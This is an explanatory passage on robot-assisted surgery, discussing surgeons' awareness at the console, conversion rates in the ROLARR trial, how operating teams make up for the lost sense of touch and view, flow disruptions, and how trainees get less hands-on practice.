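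Several surgeons remembered early operations in which, lacking a sense of touch, they had pulled too hard without realising it and, for example, snapped a suture. A couple said they had become more careful or hesitant, but none considered the lack of touch a significant problem or thought it made their operations longer. They had already learned to look for tension during years of keyhole surgery. Interviewees contrasted this with the experience of urologists who had gone straight from open prostate surgery to the robot, so a study of urologists might have found more difficulty. One bowel surgeon said the lack of touch was not a great problem "providing the instruments are in view" (Randell, Honey and colleagues, 2017, *A realist process evaluation of robot-assisted surgery*).

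Most of the surgeons recognised the feeling of immersion, and one described being able to "lose themselves" in an operation. Some thought they were concentrating harder only because they were less familiar with the robot. Two said they were just as absorbed in keyhole surgery. Some interviewees thought better concentration might improve decisions, but they couldn't explain how. One surgeon expected no effect on decisions, except that being less aware of the time might make surgeons persevere for longer.

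The answers on ergonomics were also mixed. Surgeons thought the console might be less tiring physically but more tiring mentally, because they had done fewer robotic operations than keyhole ones. Some interviewees suggested that a comfortable surgeon might persevere with a difficult operation instead of converting. Others saw conversion as a technical matter that had little to do with comfort or stress. One surgeon would, if anything, persevere longer in keyhole surgery, because having more experience with it gave them more confidence.

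Randell's group kept the awareness and ergonomics theories but added conditions to them. The surgeon needed a good relationship with the team, and only surgeons experienced with the robot would benefit from its comfort. The group did not test the other two theories further. It judged that its methods couldn't test the effect of touch, which the surgeons had not thought important anyway, and that concentration and the quality of decisions would be too hard to assess during real operations. The idea that immersion improves surgical decisions therefore remains an opinion.

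### What observers saw

The interviews were the first phase of a larger evaluation that ran alongside ROLARR, a randomised trial of robotic versus laparoscopic (keyhole) resection for rectal cancer. In the second phase, the researchers watched 22 rectal cancer operations, 16 robotic and six keyhole, at four National Health Service trusts. Randell and colleagues report that this took 202 hours. The researchers filmed nine of the operations, collected 55 questionnaires about workload and interviewed staff afterwards. They also interviewed 13 people from other surgical specialties to find out whether the results applied there.

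The observations only partly supported the reports of tunnel vision. Surgeons generally seemed to know what was happening in the room and joined in conversations, though less as the operation went on. In one operation, two trainees swapped places at the table, and the surgeon found out only by asking one of them a question. The observers saw no problems caused by a surgeon being unaware of events outside the console.

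Surgeons had more trouble keeping track of what was inside the patient. A surgeon would use one robotic instrument to hold tissue aside, move the camera to work somewhere else, and then struggle to find the instrument again. This happened often, to both experienced and inexperienced surgeons. Pulling the camera back solved the problem, but the search interrupted the operation.

The researchers wondered whether surgeons were overloaded, since they now controlled the camera and up to three instruments, but the surgeons didn't think so. One said it was easier to concentrate without having to keep correcting a junior colleague who was holding the camera. Surgeons in other specialties expected to lose sight of instruments less often because they work in a smaller space. A urologist operating in the pelvis, for example, can usually keep all the instruments in view.

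Surgeons also failed to notice instruments that the assistant had inserted at their request, and had to ask what was happening. The observers never saw this in keyhole surgery. A surgeon at the table can see the assistant's hands, and can tell roughly where the instrument's tip is from how the assistant holds the handle.

Surgeons could find the state of the robot confusing. The console can display more than 300 messages and icons, and in several operations the surgeon didn't know what a message meant. One surgeon, who had done over 100 robotic operations, saw a puzzling message and two yellow warning lights and said "it has a life of its own". The robot's arms clashed at least once in most of the operations.

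In the interviews, surgeons had said they relied on the team to warn them of problems. The observers did see staff warn surgeons about clashing arms, a gas leak and an error message. But the surgeon started nearly all the conversations, even where everyone got on well. Staff often spoke first at only one of the four sites. At another, a staff member admitted being nervous about speaking up in front of one of the surgeons. Randell and colleagues concluded that a good relationship isn't enough, and that surgeons have to encourage people to speak.

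Replies mattered as well as warnings. In one operation, the surgeon asked for an instrument that applies clips to blood vessels. The scrub practitioner, who looks after the sterile instruments, turned to get it before the surgeon had finished asking, and had it loaded and ready. The surgeon had not seen this, and nobody had spoken. Three seconds later, the surgeon asked where the instrument was, and the assistant replied that it was coming. Another surgeon explained that "a second can seem like a minute" at the console, and insisted that assistants say what they were doing as they did it.

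### How fast to work, and when to ask for help

Robotic operations in ROLARR averaged 4 hours and 59 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 21 minutes for keyhole operations. The difference fits the touch theory, but it has several other possible causes. The time was measured from the first cut to the closing of the wound, so it included docking the robot. Repositioning the robot during an operation and collisions between its arms also added time, according to the papers in Randell and colleagues' review.

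The robot's better view could also change a surgeon's pace. One surgeon in the interviews was more afraid of bleeding when dissecting with the robot, because the magnified picture showed tiny blood vessels that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Slowing down to seal a vessel is worthwhile if it would have bled badly, but it keeps the patient under anaesthetic longer for no benefit if the bleeding would have stopped by itself. The interviews can't show which happens more often.

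Surgeons can also pause more easily at a console. They aren't wearing sterile gloves and gowns, so they can step away for a drink. Some interviewees valued being able to "take five minutes" over a decision that would have felt more pressing in keyhole surgery. Klein's model suggests that pausing should help when the surgeon needs to work out what is going on in an unfamiliar situation.

When gas escapes from the abdomen, the surgeon has less room to work. A keyhole surgeon can often see the reason, perhaps a kinked tube, suction drawing out the gas, or a patient coughing because the muscle relaxant has worn off. A surgeon at the console can see the loss of space but has to ask someone why it happened. In Endsley's terms, the surgeon perceives the problem but needs help to understand it.

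The surgeons Randell's group observed did ask, and they often noticed a leak before the people at the table did. This may be because, as one of them explained, the surgeon feels the consequences first when everything suddenly becomes more difficult. The assistant has less to do inside the patient during robotic surgery, and so less reason to notice.

Surgeons asked more questions when the assistant was inexperienced, repeatedly checking whether the assistant was applying suction or pulling on the tissue. They also took their heads out of the viewer more often. In one operation, the surgeon looked up only twice. In another, after an inexperienced assistant and scrub practitioner inserted an instrument incorrectly, the surgeon regularly looked up to check on them and left the console many times to help. This kept the surgeon better informed about what was happening at the table, but interrupted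 the dissection. The position of the console also mattered, because surgeons at one site could see the assistant just by lifting their heads, while those at the other sites often had to get up.

### When to convert

A surgeon who is thinking of converting has to judge whether the operation is still making safe progress. That judgement depends on the view, the bleeding, the time already spent and the surgeon's confidence. According to the ergonomics theory, fatigue matters too. The theory is that the robot leaves an experienced surgeon less tired and stressed, and that such a surgeon converts less often. Conversions are too rare to study in 22 operations, so Randell's group tested only the first part.

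The support for it was weak. Averaged over the whole team, the workload score was lower in robotic operations (66.0) than in keyhole ones (71.1), but the reduction was in the scrub practitioner's score, and the surgeon's average rose. Surgeons rated robotic operations as less physically demanding but more mentally demanding. Those who had done more than 100 robotic operations reported less stress with the robot than in keyhole surgery, but they performed only four of the 16 robotic operations, too few for a statistical test.

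The observers also noticed that surgeons showed few signs of physical tiredness in keyhole surgery, even after hours on their feet. The surgeons had learned to stand and hold their arms in ways that saved effort, and they had the best position at the table. The assistants, by contrast, shifted from foot to foot and stretched their backs. Surgeons liked sitting at the console, but it made little difference to how tired they were.

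The ROLARR trial randomised 471 patients to test whether surgeons convert to open surgery less often with the robot, though it couldn't test whether fatigue is the reason. *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and Marshall, 2017) reports that surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 conventional keyhole operations (12.2%). After adjustment for differences between patients and surgeons, the odds of conversion were 39% lower with the robot, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 69% lower to 21% higher (p = 0.16), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

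The surgeons had much more experience of keyhole surgery than of robotic surgery, which may have hidden a benefit of the robot. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) used the surgeons' own records of how many operations they had done before each patient. It reported the odds of conversion with the robot divided by the odds in keyhole surgery, an odds ratio in which 1 means no difference. The ratio was about 0.97 for a surgeon with 30 previous robotic operations, 0.56 after 50 and 0.27 after 100, so it roughly halved each time robotic experience doubled. Experience of keyhole surgery made no noticeable difference.

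This fits the revised theory, in which only experienced robotic surgeons benefit from the comfortable console, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that surgeons get better at using the robot. The seat is as comfortable in the thirtieth operation as in the hundredth, so if physical rest were the main cause, some of the benefit should appear early. The estimates are also uncertain, because the trial had only 47 conversions, and surgeons with more robotic experience may have differed in other ways.

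Later studies make it more likely that the robot reduces conversions. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* reports a significant difference in a larger randomised trial, REAL. *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy* covers 1,284 patients in Norwegian registries.

| Study | Design | Converted with the robot | Converted in keyhole surgery |
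|---|---|---|---|
| ROLARR | Randomised | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| REAL | Randomised | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Norwegian registries | Not randomised | 2.1% | 9.6% |

The review that describes REAL attributes the difference to reach, angle and view. REAL included only tumours in the middle and lower rectum, where rigid keyhole instruments are hardest to use. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* notes signs in ROLARR that the robot helped most with low tumours and in men, who tend to have a narrower pelvis. This suggests that the instruments and camera are the main reason for the difference, but it doesn't rule out fatigue, since the most awkward operations are probably also the most tiring.

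A lower conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, however, because surgeons decide for themselves when to convert, and in ROLARR they knew which method they were using. The rate would fall if the robot made operations easier, but also if surgeons sitting comfortably at the console lost track of time and carried on when they should have converted. A surgeon who trusts keyhole surgery more might instead give up on the robot sooner, which would raise the rate.

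If surgeons often persisted too long with the robot, complications should be more common in robotic surgery. *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, a meta-analysis, found no sign of this. In rectal surgery, the risk of conversion with the robot was less than half that in keyhole surgery (a ratio of 0.44), but the risk of complications was almost the same (0.98). This is reassuring about surgeons' judgement on average, although late conversions could still have harmed a few patients. It is a little disappointing that fewer conversions did not lead to noticeably fewer complications, since patients who have a conversion tend to recover less well. Perhaps those patients do worse mainly because their operations were difficult to begin with.

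### Is immersion good for the patient?

The best argument for immersion is that dissection needs close attention, and the console provides an excellent view and few reasons to look away. Randell's group cites earlier research linking irrelevant conversation in the operating room to mental fatigue and stress in surgeons. The group's own observations suggested that robotic surgery can reduce distraction and improve concentration, but only when an experienced assistant or scrub practitioner supports the surgeon. One surgeon said in an interview that it was possible to become immersed with a trusted assistant, but that with anyone else the surgeon was "constantly looking" to see where the assistant was pointing the instrument.

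The surgeon still hears the room through the console's speakers, and urologists told the researchers that they heard more during robotic operations than when they operated at the table. Teams typically played music during keyhole operations but never during the robotic parts that the researchers observed. One surgeon had to ask an anaesthetist who was talking loudly on a mobile phone to leave the room.

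Silence, too, makes it harder for surgeons at the console to follow what the team is doing, because they rely on their hearing. The surgeon who kept up with events by listening to the banter would have learned less in a quiet room.

The argument against immersion is that the surgeon may miss problems that begin outside the console's view. Clanahan and Awad (2023) warn in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* that a surgeon with their head in the console may not notice that staff have changed shifts or that someone has left to fetch equipment. They add that bedside assistants often become disengaged during long operations, in which case nobody may be watching closely.

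A urologist told Randell's group about an operation two or three years earlier. The surgeon had removed a patient's prostate and was starting to sew the remaining parts together. The anaesthetist was a locum who was new to robotic surgery and to the team. The surgeon could hear that the staff were restless and talking to the anaesthetist, but the anaesthetist said nothing to the surgeon. Then a senior nurse came over and said they would have to disconnect the robot because the patient was unwell. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died on the table, presumably after a heart attack.

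The surgeon told the researchers that trouble on the monitors would have been visible at the table, but that at the console, "I just thought things were going swimmingly". This is one person's memory of one case, and an earlier warning might not have saved the patient. The locum's silence would have been a failure in any kind of surgery, but at the table the surgeon could also have learned of the trouble from the monitors.

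Such events are rare enough that 22 operations would probably not include one, as Randell and colleagues acknowledge, so the lack of harm in their study is weak evidence that immersion is safe. It is more worrying that staff in most of these operating rooms rarely started a conversation, because surgeons become immersed when they trust the team to tell them about problems.

### Measuring situation awareness

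The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to ask people factual questions while they work. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and questions the participant. A surgeon might have to give the patient's blood pressure, say where the third instrument is, or predict what will happen if the bleeding continues. The experimenter then compares the answers with the facts. Nobody can stop a real operation like this, so the method is limited to simulators.

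A simpler option is to ask surgeons how aware they felt, as Randell's group did in the interviews, but people can't report what they failed to notice. The urologist would presumably have claimed to be fully aware of the situation until the nurse came over.

Observers in Randell's group rated behaviour using the Observational Teamwork Assessment for Surgery, which scores teams from 0 to 6 on several behaviours, including how well they monitor the situation. A score of 3 means that the behaviour neither helped nor hindered the team. Overall teamwork scores averaged 3.58 in robotic operations and 3.57 in keyhole ones. The surgeon and assistant's monitoring score showed no statistically significant correlation with the share of the operation that used the robot (correlation 0.21).

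This is weak evidence that the console does no harm to awareness. With 22 operations, a correlation has to be above about 0.42 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The score also combines the surgeon with the assistant, who stood at the table and could see the patient. Observers can only rate what people do, so a surgeon who keeps asking what is happening may appear very attentive, even though the surgeon only needs to ask because they can't see it.

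Newer rating scales have some of the same limits. Clanahan and Awad describe one for robotic surgery, the Robotic-Assisted Surgery Oxford Non-Technical Skills tool, which assesses teamwork. They also cite a study at several hospitals that found more near misses among robotic teams with poor non-technical skills, including limited awareness of the patient's condition. The link is plausible, but poor skills may not fully explain it, because people find it harder to keep track of everything when an operation is already going badly.

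Researchers also have to decide whose awareness to measure. Randell and colleagues' review describes theories in which awareness belongs to the team. In heart surgery, for example, the surgeon and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, each have part of the information they need and get the rest from each other. On this view, a surgeon doesn't have to know the patient's blood pressure at every moment, as long as someone else does and speaks up in time. In the urologist's case, other people in the room already knew that something was wrong. A test of the team's combined knowledge would have missed the problem, which was how long it took anyone to tell the surgeon.

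## How does the team make up for what the surgeon cannot see or feel?

The urologist at the console knew less about the patient's condition than the staff at the table, and learned of it only when a nurse walked over. Teams in robotic surgery have to pass on information like this throughout an operation, though usually about smaller matters. In open and keyhole surgery, the team stands close together around the patient and notices a great deal without being told. A surgeon at a console is typically 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026), and has to get much of that information from colleagues.

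Cao and Taylor (2004), in *Effects of New Technology on the Operating Room Team*, compared the flow of information during gallbladder removal with and without a robot. They found large differences in the amount and kind of information the surgeon needed. Later researchers spent months in operating rooms watching how teams supply that information.

### Inside two American hospitals

Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019), in *Sensing (Co)operations*, describe 14 months of fieldwork at two US teaching hospitals. They watched 31 operations, 16 of them robotic, following two abdominal surgeons at one hospital and a gynaecological surgeon at the other. They stayed with the nurses from the first preparations until the room was clean again, filmed 12 of the operations with four cameras, and interviewed surgeons, trainees, assistants and nurses. The study shows how teams try to cope, but three surgeons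 are too few to show how often they succeed.

Surgeons compared learning the robot to scuba diving inside the patient, and talked of "getting lost" or "getting turned around" in the magnified view. One had done 7,000 to 8,000 open hysterectomies and could have done one blindfolded, by feel. That skill no longer helped on the robot, so the surgeon had to relearn how to navigate by sight. A surgeon who gets lost can cut into the bladder or rectum, though the same surgeon said that people learning open surgery make this type of mistake too.

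These were memories of learning, and the researchers don't describe seeing an experienced surgeon get lost. They did watch a trainee push tissue aside with an instrument, unable to find an ovary no bigger than an almond. The supervising surgeon, at a second console, pointed to it with a green arrow that appeared on both their screens. Soon afterwards the surgeon shouted "Stop! Stop! See the vessel?", but blood from a nicked vessel quickly filled the cavity, covered the camera and halted the operation. A second person looking at the same picture can help a great deal, but only as fast as they can speak and the person operating can react.

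In another operation, the surgeon and the rest of the team were looking at different pictures without knowing it. The surgeon said that the view on the right was totally blurry, but the picture on the room's monitors was sharp. The console has a separate camera channel for each eye, so the monitors may have been showing the clear one. The surgeon realised that the pictures differed and pressed a button that sent the console's view to the monitors, so everyone could see the blur.

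The bedside assistant took the endoscope out, wiped it and put it back, which cleared the view for about a minute. A second wipe didn't help for long either, and the surgeon said the whole view was fogging. The team decided to warm the endoscope, and the surgeon suggested that the position of the port might be to blame. When the warmed endoscope fogged as well, the surgeon walked over to the table and told the assistant to turn down the suction machine because it was too noisy. The assistant then detached and reattached the tube that carries gas into the abdomen, and found a kink in it. Once the kink was fixed, the view stayed clear for the rest of the operation.

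The surgeon noticed the fault first, but the cause was at the bedside, where the assistant found it by handling the tube. Cheatle and colleagues also note that the surgeon stopped complaining about noise once the picture came back. They take this as a sign that losing one sense affects the others. The complaints could equally have come from ordinary irritation at being unable to work.

In the third episode, the team was watching the monitors and thought the surgeon was moving an instrument dangerously close to the patient's bladder. The assistant said, "Careful Doc, you're getting close to the bladder", and the scrub nurse called out more loudly. The surgeon dismissed the warnings and carried on. The researchers couldn't easily tell whether the instrument had changed course.

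In an interview about moments like this, the surgeon remembered a team member who "wanted to replace my judgment with his". The surgeon dealt with it after the operation, since there was a hierarchy and the team member wasn't going to have the final say. "Now, looking back, I'm not sure; he might've been right," the surgeon said. The paper doesn't connect this memory to the bladder warning, so we can't conclude that the surgeon came to regret that decision.

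The surgeon may have been right to carry on. The team was watching flat screens, where an instrument in front of the bladder can appear to touch it, while the surgeon had a 3D view. But the surgeon couldn't feel the bladder, and an assistant who has watched hundreds of operations may recognise trouble early. In open surgery, few people away from the table could have seen enough to object.

Most of the help that Cheatle and colleagues saw was more routine. One assistant described watching both the robot and the screen while listening to the anaesthetist's monitors, and asking if everything was all right when their pitch changed. Surgeons particularly need this help during a bleed, because they may not find the spot again if they look away from the viewer. One surgeon compared stopping to leaving a motorway, where a driver has to pull over before braking.

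The assistant depends on the surgeon too. When inserting a new instrument, the assistant can see its tip only if the surgeon points the camera at it. In one operation, the surgeon was half hidden behind a rack of equipment and hadn't noticed the assistant waiting, so the assistant had to call out, "You gotta follow me".

Some surgeons also made up for the missing touch themselves once the robotic part was over. They put on sterile gloves, went to the table and rolled the stitched tissue between their fingers before letting the team close the wound. This check can confirm that a repair is sound, but it comes too late to guide the dissection.

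### Who takes over which tasks

When these arrangements last, they change people's jobs. *Losing Touch*, a 25-month field study of the da Vinci by Anastasia Sergeeva, Samer Faraj and Marleen Huysman, starts from the surgeon's body. It reports that the robot both added to and took away from what surgeons could do in four respects: touch, sight, hearing and dexterity. Colleagues adapted by moving around the room, redistributing tasks and finding new ways to respond to one another. Combined with what the American and English observers saw, the exchange looks roughly like this:

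| Ability | What the surgeon gains | What the surgeon loses | How people make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | A magnified view with depth | The sight of the patient's body, the robot's arms and colleagues | Staff warn of collisions and say what they are doing |
| Touch | Nothing, without force feedback | The feel of the tissue | The surgeon reads visual signs, and may check the result by hand |
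| Hearing | For some, clearer speech from the room | The sound of tissue as it is cut | The assistant listens to the monitors and to the anaesthetist |
| Dexterity | Jointed instruments, and direct control of the camera | The ability to take an instrument out of the assistant's hand | The scrub practitioner guides the assistant |

Fadden, in *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*, an article based on the study, explains how tasks moved between staff. Trainee surgeons moved to the console because that was now where they could learn. Nurses took their place beside the patient and took on surgical tasks that required new skills. The anaesthetist became responsible for the safety of the whole patient and had to plan for emergencies differently. Over time the hospital gained new specialists, such as the "robotic surgical nurse", and the status of different groups shifted. Sergeeva,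 Huysman and Faraj (2015), in *Transforming work practices of operating room teams*, had earlier reported that expertise at a major teaching hospital moved as people did.

The English fieldwork described in the previous section helps explain why nurses gain these tasks. In *How do team experience and relationships shape new divisions of labour*, Randell, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2021) add ten other bowel operations to the 22 for rectal cancer, for a total of 32, 21 of them robotic. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon and the assistant worked as a pair, supported by the scrub practitioner. If a junior assistant struggled, the surgeon could take the instrument, but at the console "you can tell but not show", as one surgeon put it.

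Some hospitals responded by giving the assistant's job to experienced nurses and operating department practitioners. Others still used junior doctors, who often knew less about the robot than the scrub practitioner did. In those operations, the assistant and the scrub practitioner worked as a pair. During one, the surgeon asked the scrub practitioner to explain to the assistant, a newly qualified doctor, how a locking clip for blood vessels worked, and then had the doctor practise closing one. The doctor later used such a clip on a vessel inside the patient. The scrub practitioner also taught the doctor to use suction and to insert and remove swabs.

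These new responsibilities gave nurses a larger part in the operation, which they did not always want. Scrub practitioners who hadn't trained as assistants saw putting robotic instruments into a patient as outside their role and were unsure whether they should do it, but all of them did when a surgeon asked. Junior doctors were more willing to accept a scrub practitioner's help if the surgeon had openly acknowledged the practitioner's expertise.

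Vendors also help fill the gaps. Stryker requires a product specialist to support its bone-cutting robot, Mako. Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery* that people overlook this kind of coordination when they think of robotic surgery as something between one surgeon and one machine. Intuitive offers hospitals a service that sends its engineers a record of events in the da Vinci, down to a small tremor in a loosening joint. An assistant told Cheatle and colleagues that if a surgeon felt an arm jerk, the company could match this to a code logged at that moment and have a technician there within 24 hours. The service recovers some information about the machine's state, though usually after the surgeon needed it.

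Giving all this help takes some effort. Catchpole and colleagues review a study of 15 robotic prostate removals in Sweden, in which assistants held their necks in demanding positions for 58% of the operation, compared with 24% for console surgeons. In 43 German operations, anaesthetists rated the mental demands and distractions higher than surgeons did. Neither comparison included keyhole surgery, where assistants and anaesthetists may also find the work demanding. The comparisons therefore show how the strain is divided among the team in a robotic operation, but not how much of it the robot caused.

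### Counting the interruptions

Field notes can show how a team solves problems, but not how often problems occur. To measure their frequency, researchers count flow disruptions, which are events that interrupt the normal progress of an operation, such as a missing instrument or a request that the surgeon has to repeat.

*Using Flow Disruptions to Examine System Safety in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* sets out a typical procedure. An observer in the operating room writes a short description of each event, notes when it happened, scores its severity, and puts it into one of eight categories: communication, coordination, equipment, training, the environment, the patient, the surgical task, or external factors, such as an unrelated phone call.

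Other researchers have relied on recordings. Tiferes, Hussein and colleagues (2016), in *The Loud Surgeon behind the Console*, recorded 37 robotic operations, totalling 130 hours of console time, with three overhead cameras, the console's own video and a lapel microphone for each of eight team members. They analysed only one operation in detail, so the paper mainly demonstrates a method. In another study, which Catchpole and colleagues review, the same researchers searched the console video for moments when the instruments stopped moving. This method relies less on an observer's judgement, but it misses any disruption during which the surgeon keeps operating.

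Catchpole and colleagues report that observers counted an average of 9.62 disruptions an hour in 89 robotic operations at a Los Angeles hospital. The main causes were coordination, communication, equipment and training. Disruptions were most frequent while the team was docking the robot and least frequent after the surgeon had finished at the console.

*Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes* reports more than twice that rate in 61 robotic prostate removals, with 4,027 disruptions, or 20.52 an hour. The hourly rate was 25.6 before the surgeon sat down at the console, 20.1 during the console work and 19.1 afterwards. External factors accounted for 56% of the disruptions, training for 17%, equipment for 10%, coordination for 7% and communication for 4%.

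The two studies probably differ less than they seem. Without the external factors, the rate in the prostate operations falls to about 9 an hour, though some of the Los Angeles disruptions may have been external too. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2025 review, found that researchers tended to use their own categories and often didn't define them clearly. An argument over a missing instrument could be classed as a coordination problem in one study and a communication problem in another.

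It is also unclear whether robots cause more disruptions than other methods. Catchpole and colleagues say that most kinds of surgery have one every 5 to 15 minutes, so the Los Angeles operations were within the normal range. They knew of no direct comparison, but they thought that robotic surgery had disproportionately many problems with equipment and training. The 2025 review quotes an example from the Los Angeles study in which a curved needle caught on a port. The surgeon couldn't feel the resistance, the needle broke off inside the patient, and the team had to search for it for a long time.

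Experience seems to help. Surgeons who had done fewer than 250 robotic operations had about 13 disruptions an hour, and those who had done more than 700 had about 8. Catchpole and colleagues think surgeons learn the technical skills long before their 700th operation, so they credit the later improvement to better communication and to surgeons learning to anticipate problems for the whole team. This is plausible, but the most experienced surgeons may also have worked with colleagues they knew better or done easier operations. The researchers didn't measure how well the team members knew one another.

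Most of these interruptions are minor. In the prostate study, observers judged that 91% had only a potential impact, 9% had a clear one, and three of the 4,027 were high risk. A study of 32 operations involving trainees estimated that each disruption added 2.4 minutes. That estimate can't apply to every kind of disruption, because 20 an hour would then take up 48 minutes. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2023) cites other research in which disruptions took up 20% of operating time.

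The evidence on whether disruptions harm patients is mixed. Clanahan and Awad cite a study that linked communication disruptions to longer operations and greater blood loss, but causation could also run the other way, since bleeding gives a team more to discuss and more chances to misunderstand each other. Wong and Crowe mention research that found no conclusive evidence of harm, possibly because teams recover well. They add that some interruptions are useful, such as a pause to think or an urgent message.

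Counting disruptions also misses the failure that matters most here, which is when nobody tells the surgeon that the patient is deteriorating. The operation continues without interruption, so the observer has nothing to record.

### Why the help can fail

Good teamwork at a distance relies heavily on anticipation, which takes practice with the same people. Staff at one of the English hospitals told Randell and colleagues that robotic prostate removals went the same way every time, so scrub staff and trainees knew what to do without asking. Assistants on the bowel teams still asked before applying suction or pulling on tissue, though experienced assistants pull on tissue unprompted in keyhole surgery. The surgeons were also still working out what they could manage alone. When a trainee offered to pull harder, one surgeon said yes but wanted to wait because the operation was making decent progress.

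Wong and Crowe cite a study in which exchanges were five times shorter when the team had anticipated the surgeon's request. A newcomer disrupts this anticipation. According to *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery*, a 2024 review, several studies treated the arrival of a new team member as an interruption in itself. Teaching hospitals rotate trainees and every hospital changes shifts, so few teams can avoid newcomers for long.

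People at a distance also have to hear each other. In the Los Angeles research, nearly 60% of communication disruptions were messages repeated because someone hadn't heard or acknowledged them. Clanahan and Awad describe muffled speakers and patchy sound, and English teams told Randell's group that the speakers sometimes didn't work at all. In *Challenges and opportunities in the implementation of a new robotic system* (2026), one interviewee said the da Vinci's limited sound quality could be a problem for foreign nurses who didn't yet speak German well.

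An assistant can misunderstand a request even when they hear it clearly. The surgeon sees the inside of the abdomen through a camera and the assistant stands beside the patient, so "left" may mean a different direction to each of them. In one study that Wong and Crowe describe, surgeons gave complete instructions only 47% of the time, and the team acted faster when the instructions were complete.

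The surgeon and the assistant can replace some speech with gestures because they share the camera's picture. Wong and Crowe report that 66% of interactions between surgeon and assistant were non-verbal, compared with only 25% between surgeon and scrub nurse, because the surgeon can hardly see what the nurse is doing. Muffled speech therefore most disrupts the surgeon's communication with the scrub nurse, who prepares the instruments.

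Team members find it hardest to speak up when they have to contradict the surgeon. *Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses* (2026) notes that in operating rooms generally, nurses are less likely to raise concerns if they fear a bad reaction or punishment. Their silence is more serious in robotic surgery because the surgeon has fewer other ways to learn of a problem. Wong and Crowe observe that the bedside assistant is often the least experienced member of the team, or the one who changes most often. The assistant may therefore be the least willing to report a problem, despite being the best placed to see it.

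Surgeons can encourage the team to speak up. At two of the four English hospitals, Randell and colleagues heard surgeons repeatedly urge the staff at the table to describe their actions and voice any doubts. One regularly asked the assistant how things were going in general, rather than about a particular task. A surgeon at a third hospital made a point of chatting before operations so that people would find it easier to talk later.

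A surgeon's reaction to one warning probably affects whether the team gives the next one. The assistant who called out about the bladder spoke without hesitation, which suggests that the team didn't feel silenced. But a team that keeps getting curt answers may start to speak up only when it is certain, and by then the instrument may already have done the damage.

### Do robots bring teams closer together?

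Some of the same evidence is more hopeful. Catchpole and colleagues summarise a new theory that emerged when Randell's group asked surgeons how they coped with the distance. Because people at a distance have to be explicit, they may communicate better than a keyhole team does. The observers found some support for this. In robotic operations, surgeons made longer requests and did more to get people's attention, for example by using their names. Staff confirmed aloud that they were dealing with a request, whereas a keyhole team would have acted without speaking.

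The robot also lets more people contribute. Everyone in the room can follow the operation on the monitors, and a scrub practitioner who teaches a junior doctor to apply clips has more influence over the operation. In Fadden's article, Faraj describes a good surgical team as one whose members know what is coming next.

Staff disagree about whether communication can be harder in robotic surgery than in other kinds. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance*, a 2025 survey of 87 people, about 39% agreed that it can be and 51% disagreed. One respondent commented that some aspects of communication were worse on the robot and some better. Sixty-one of the respondents were robotic surgeons, who may not be the best judges of whether the people at the table can hear them. Respondents agreed much more about the remedy, with 93% wanting specific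 communication training for the whole team.

More talk is weak evidence of better teamwork, since a team also talks more when many of its messages need repeating. In the English rectal operations, teamwork scores were almost identical for robotic and keyhole surgery, which suggests that the extra talk roughly made up for what the team had lost. Closer collaboration seems to develop where the surgeon invites it and the staff are experienced enough to respond. It may also be quite specific to the robot. Randell and colleagues found that when the same people went back to keyhole surgery, they returned to their old division of labour.

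## Do surgeons still acquire and keep the skills they need?

Most of the surgeons in the studies so far had learned to operate at the table before they used a console. The English bowel surgeons, for instance, already had years of experience in keyhole surgery. Surgeons who train today may never get that much experience at the table, and older surgeons who now work mostly at the console may get out of practice.

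The best-known research on how surgeons learn robotic surgery comes from Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines two studies. In one, Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals. In the other, Beane interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 top-tier American teaching hospitals. The senior surgeons had identified some trainees as high performers and others as average. The interviews were blinded, presumably so that Beane didn't know which trainees were in which group.

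Beane reports in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) that the fieldwork covered 94 operations and 478 hours. Beane mentions hundreds of procedures in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018), so the figure of 94 may leave some out.

### Why trainees get less practice

Open surgery usually takes two people. While one surgeon cuts, the other has to hold the tissue taut or keep the bowel out of the way. A senior surgeon can't do most of the operation alone, so the trainee (a resident, in American hospitals) has to take part. Residents start with the easier steps and move on to harder ones, next to someone who can take over at once.

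*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) contrasts two prostate operations in the training of a senior resident, Kristen. In the open operation, Kristen leads and the senior surgeon guides, with all four hands mostly inside the patient. The senior surgeon eventually backs away, and Kristen closes the wound, leaving the last row of stitches to a junior resident. Six months later, Kristen watches from a console while the senior surgeon does a four-hour robotic prostate operation. Kristen will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes.

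A resident is optional in robotic surgery because the senior surgeon controls the camera and all the robotic instruments, including the one that holds tissue aside. Residents either stand at the bedside and suction out smoke and fluid, or watch from a second console. The senior surgeon knows that residents need practice, but also that they would be slower and make more mistakes.

A senior surgeon can also take back control more easily in robotic surgery. In open surgery, a resident who loses the scalpel still has tissue to hold. At the console, the senior surgeon taps a touch screen and the resident has nothing left to do. One resident described this as being "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". Beane says surgeons "helicopter taught", commenting constantly in front of the whole team and periodically taking the controls away.

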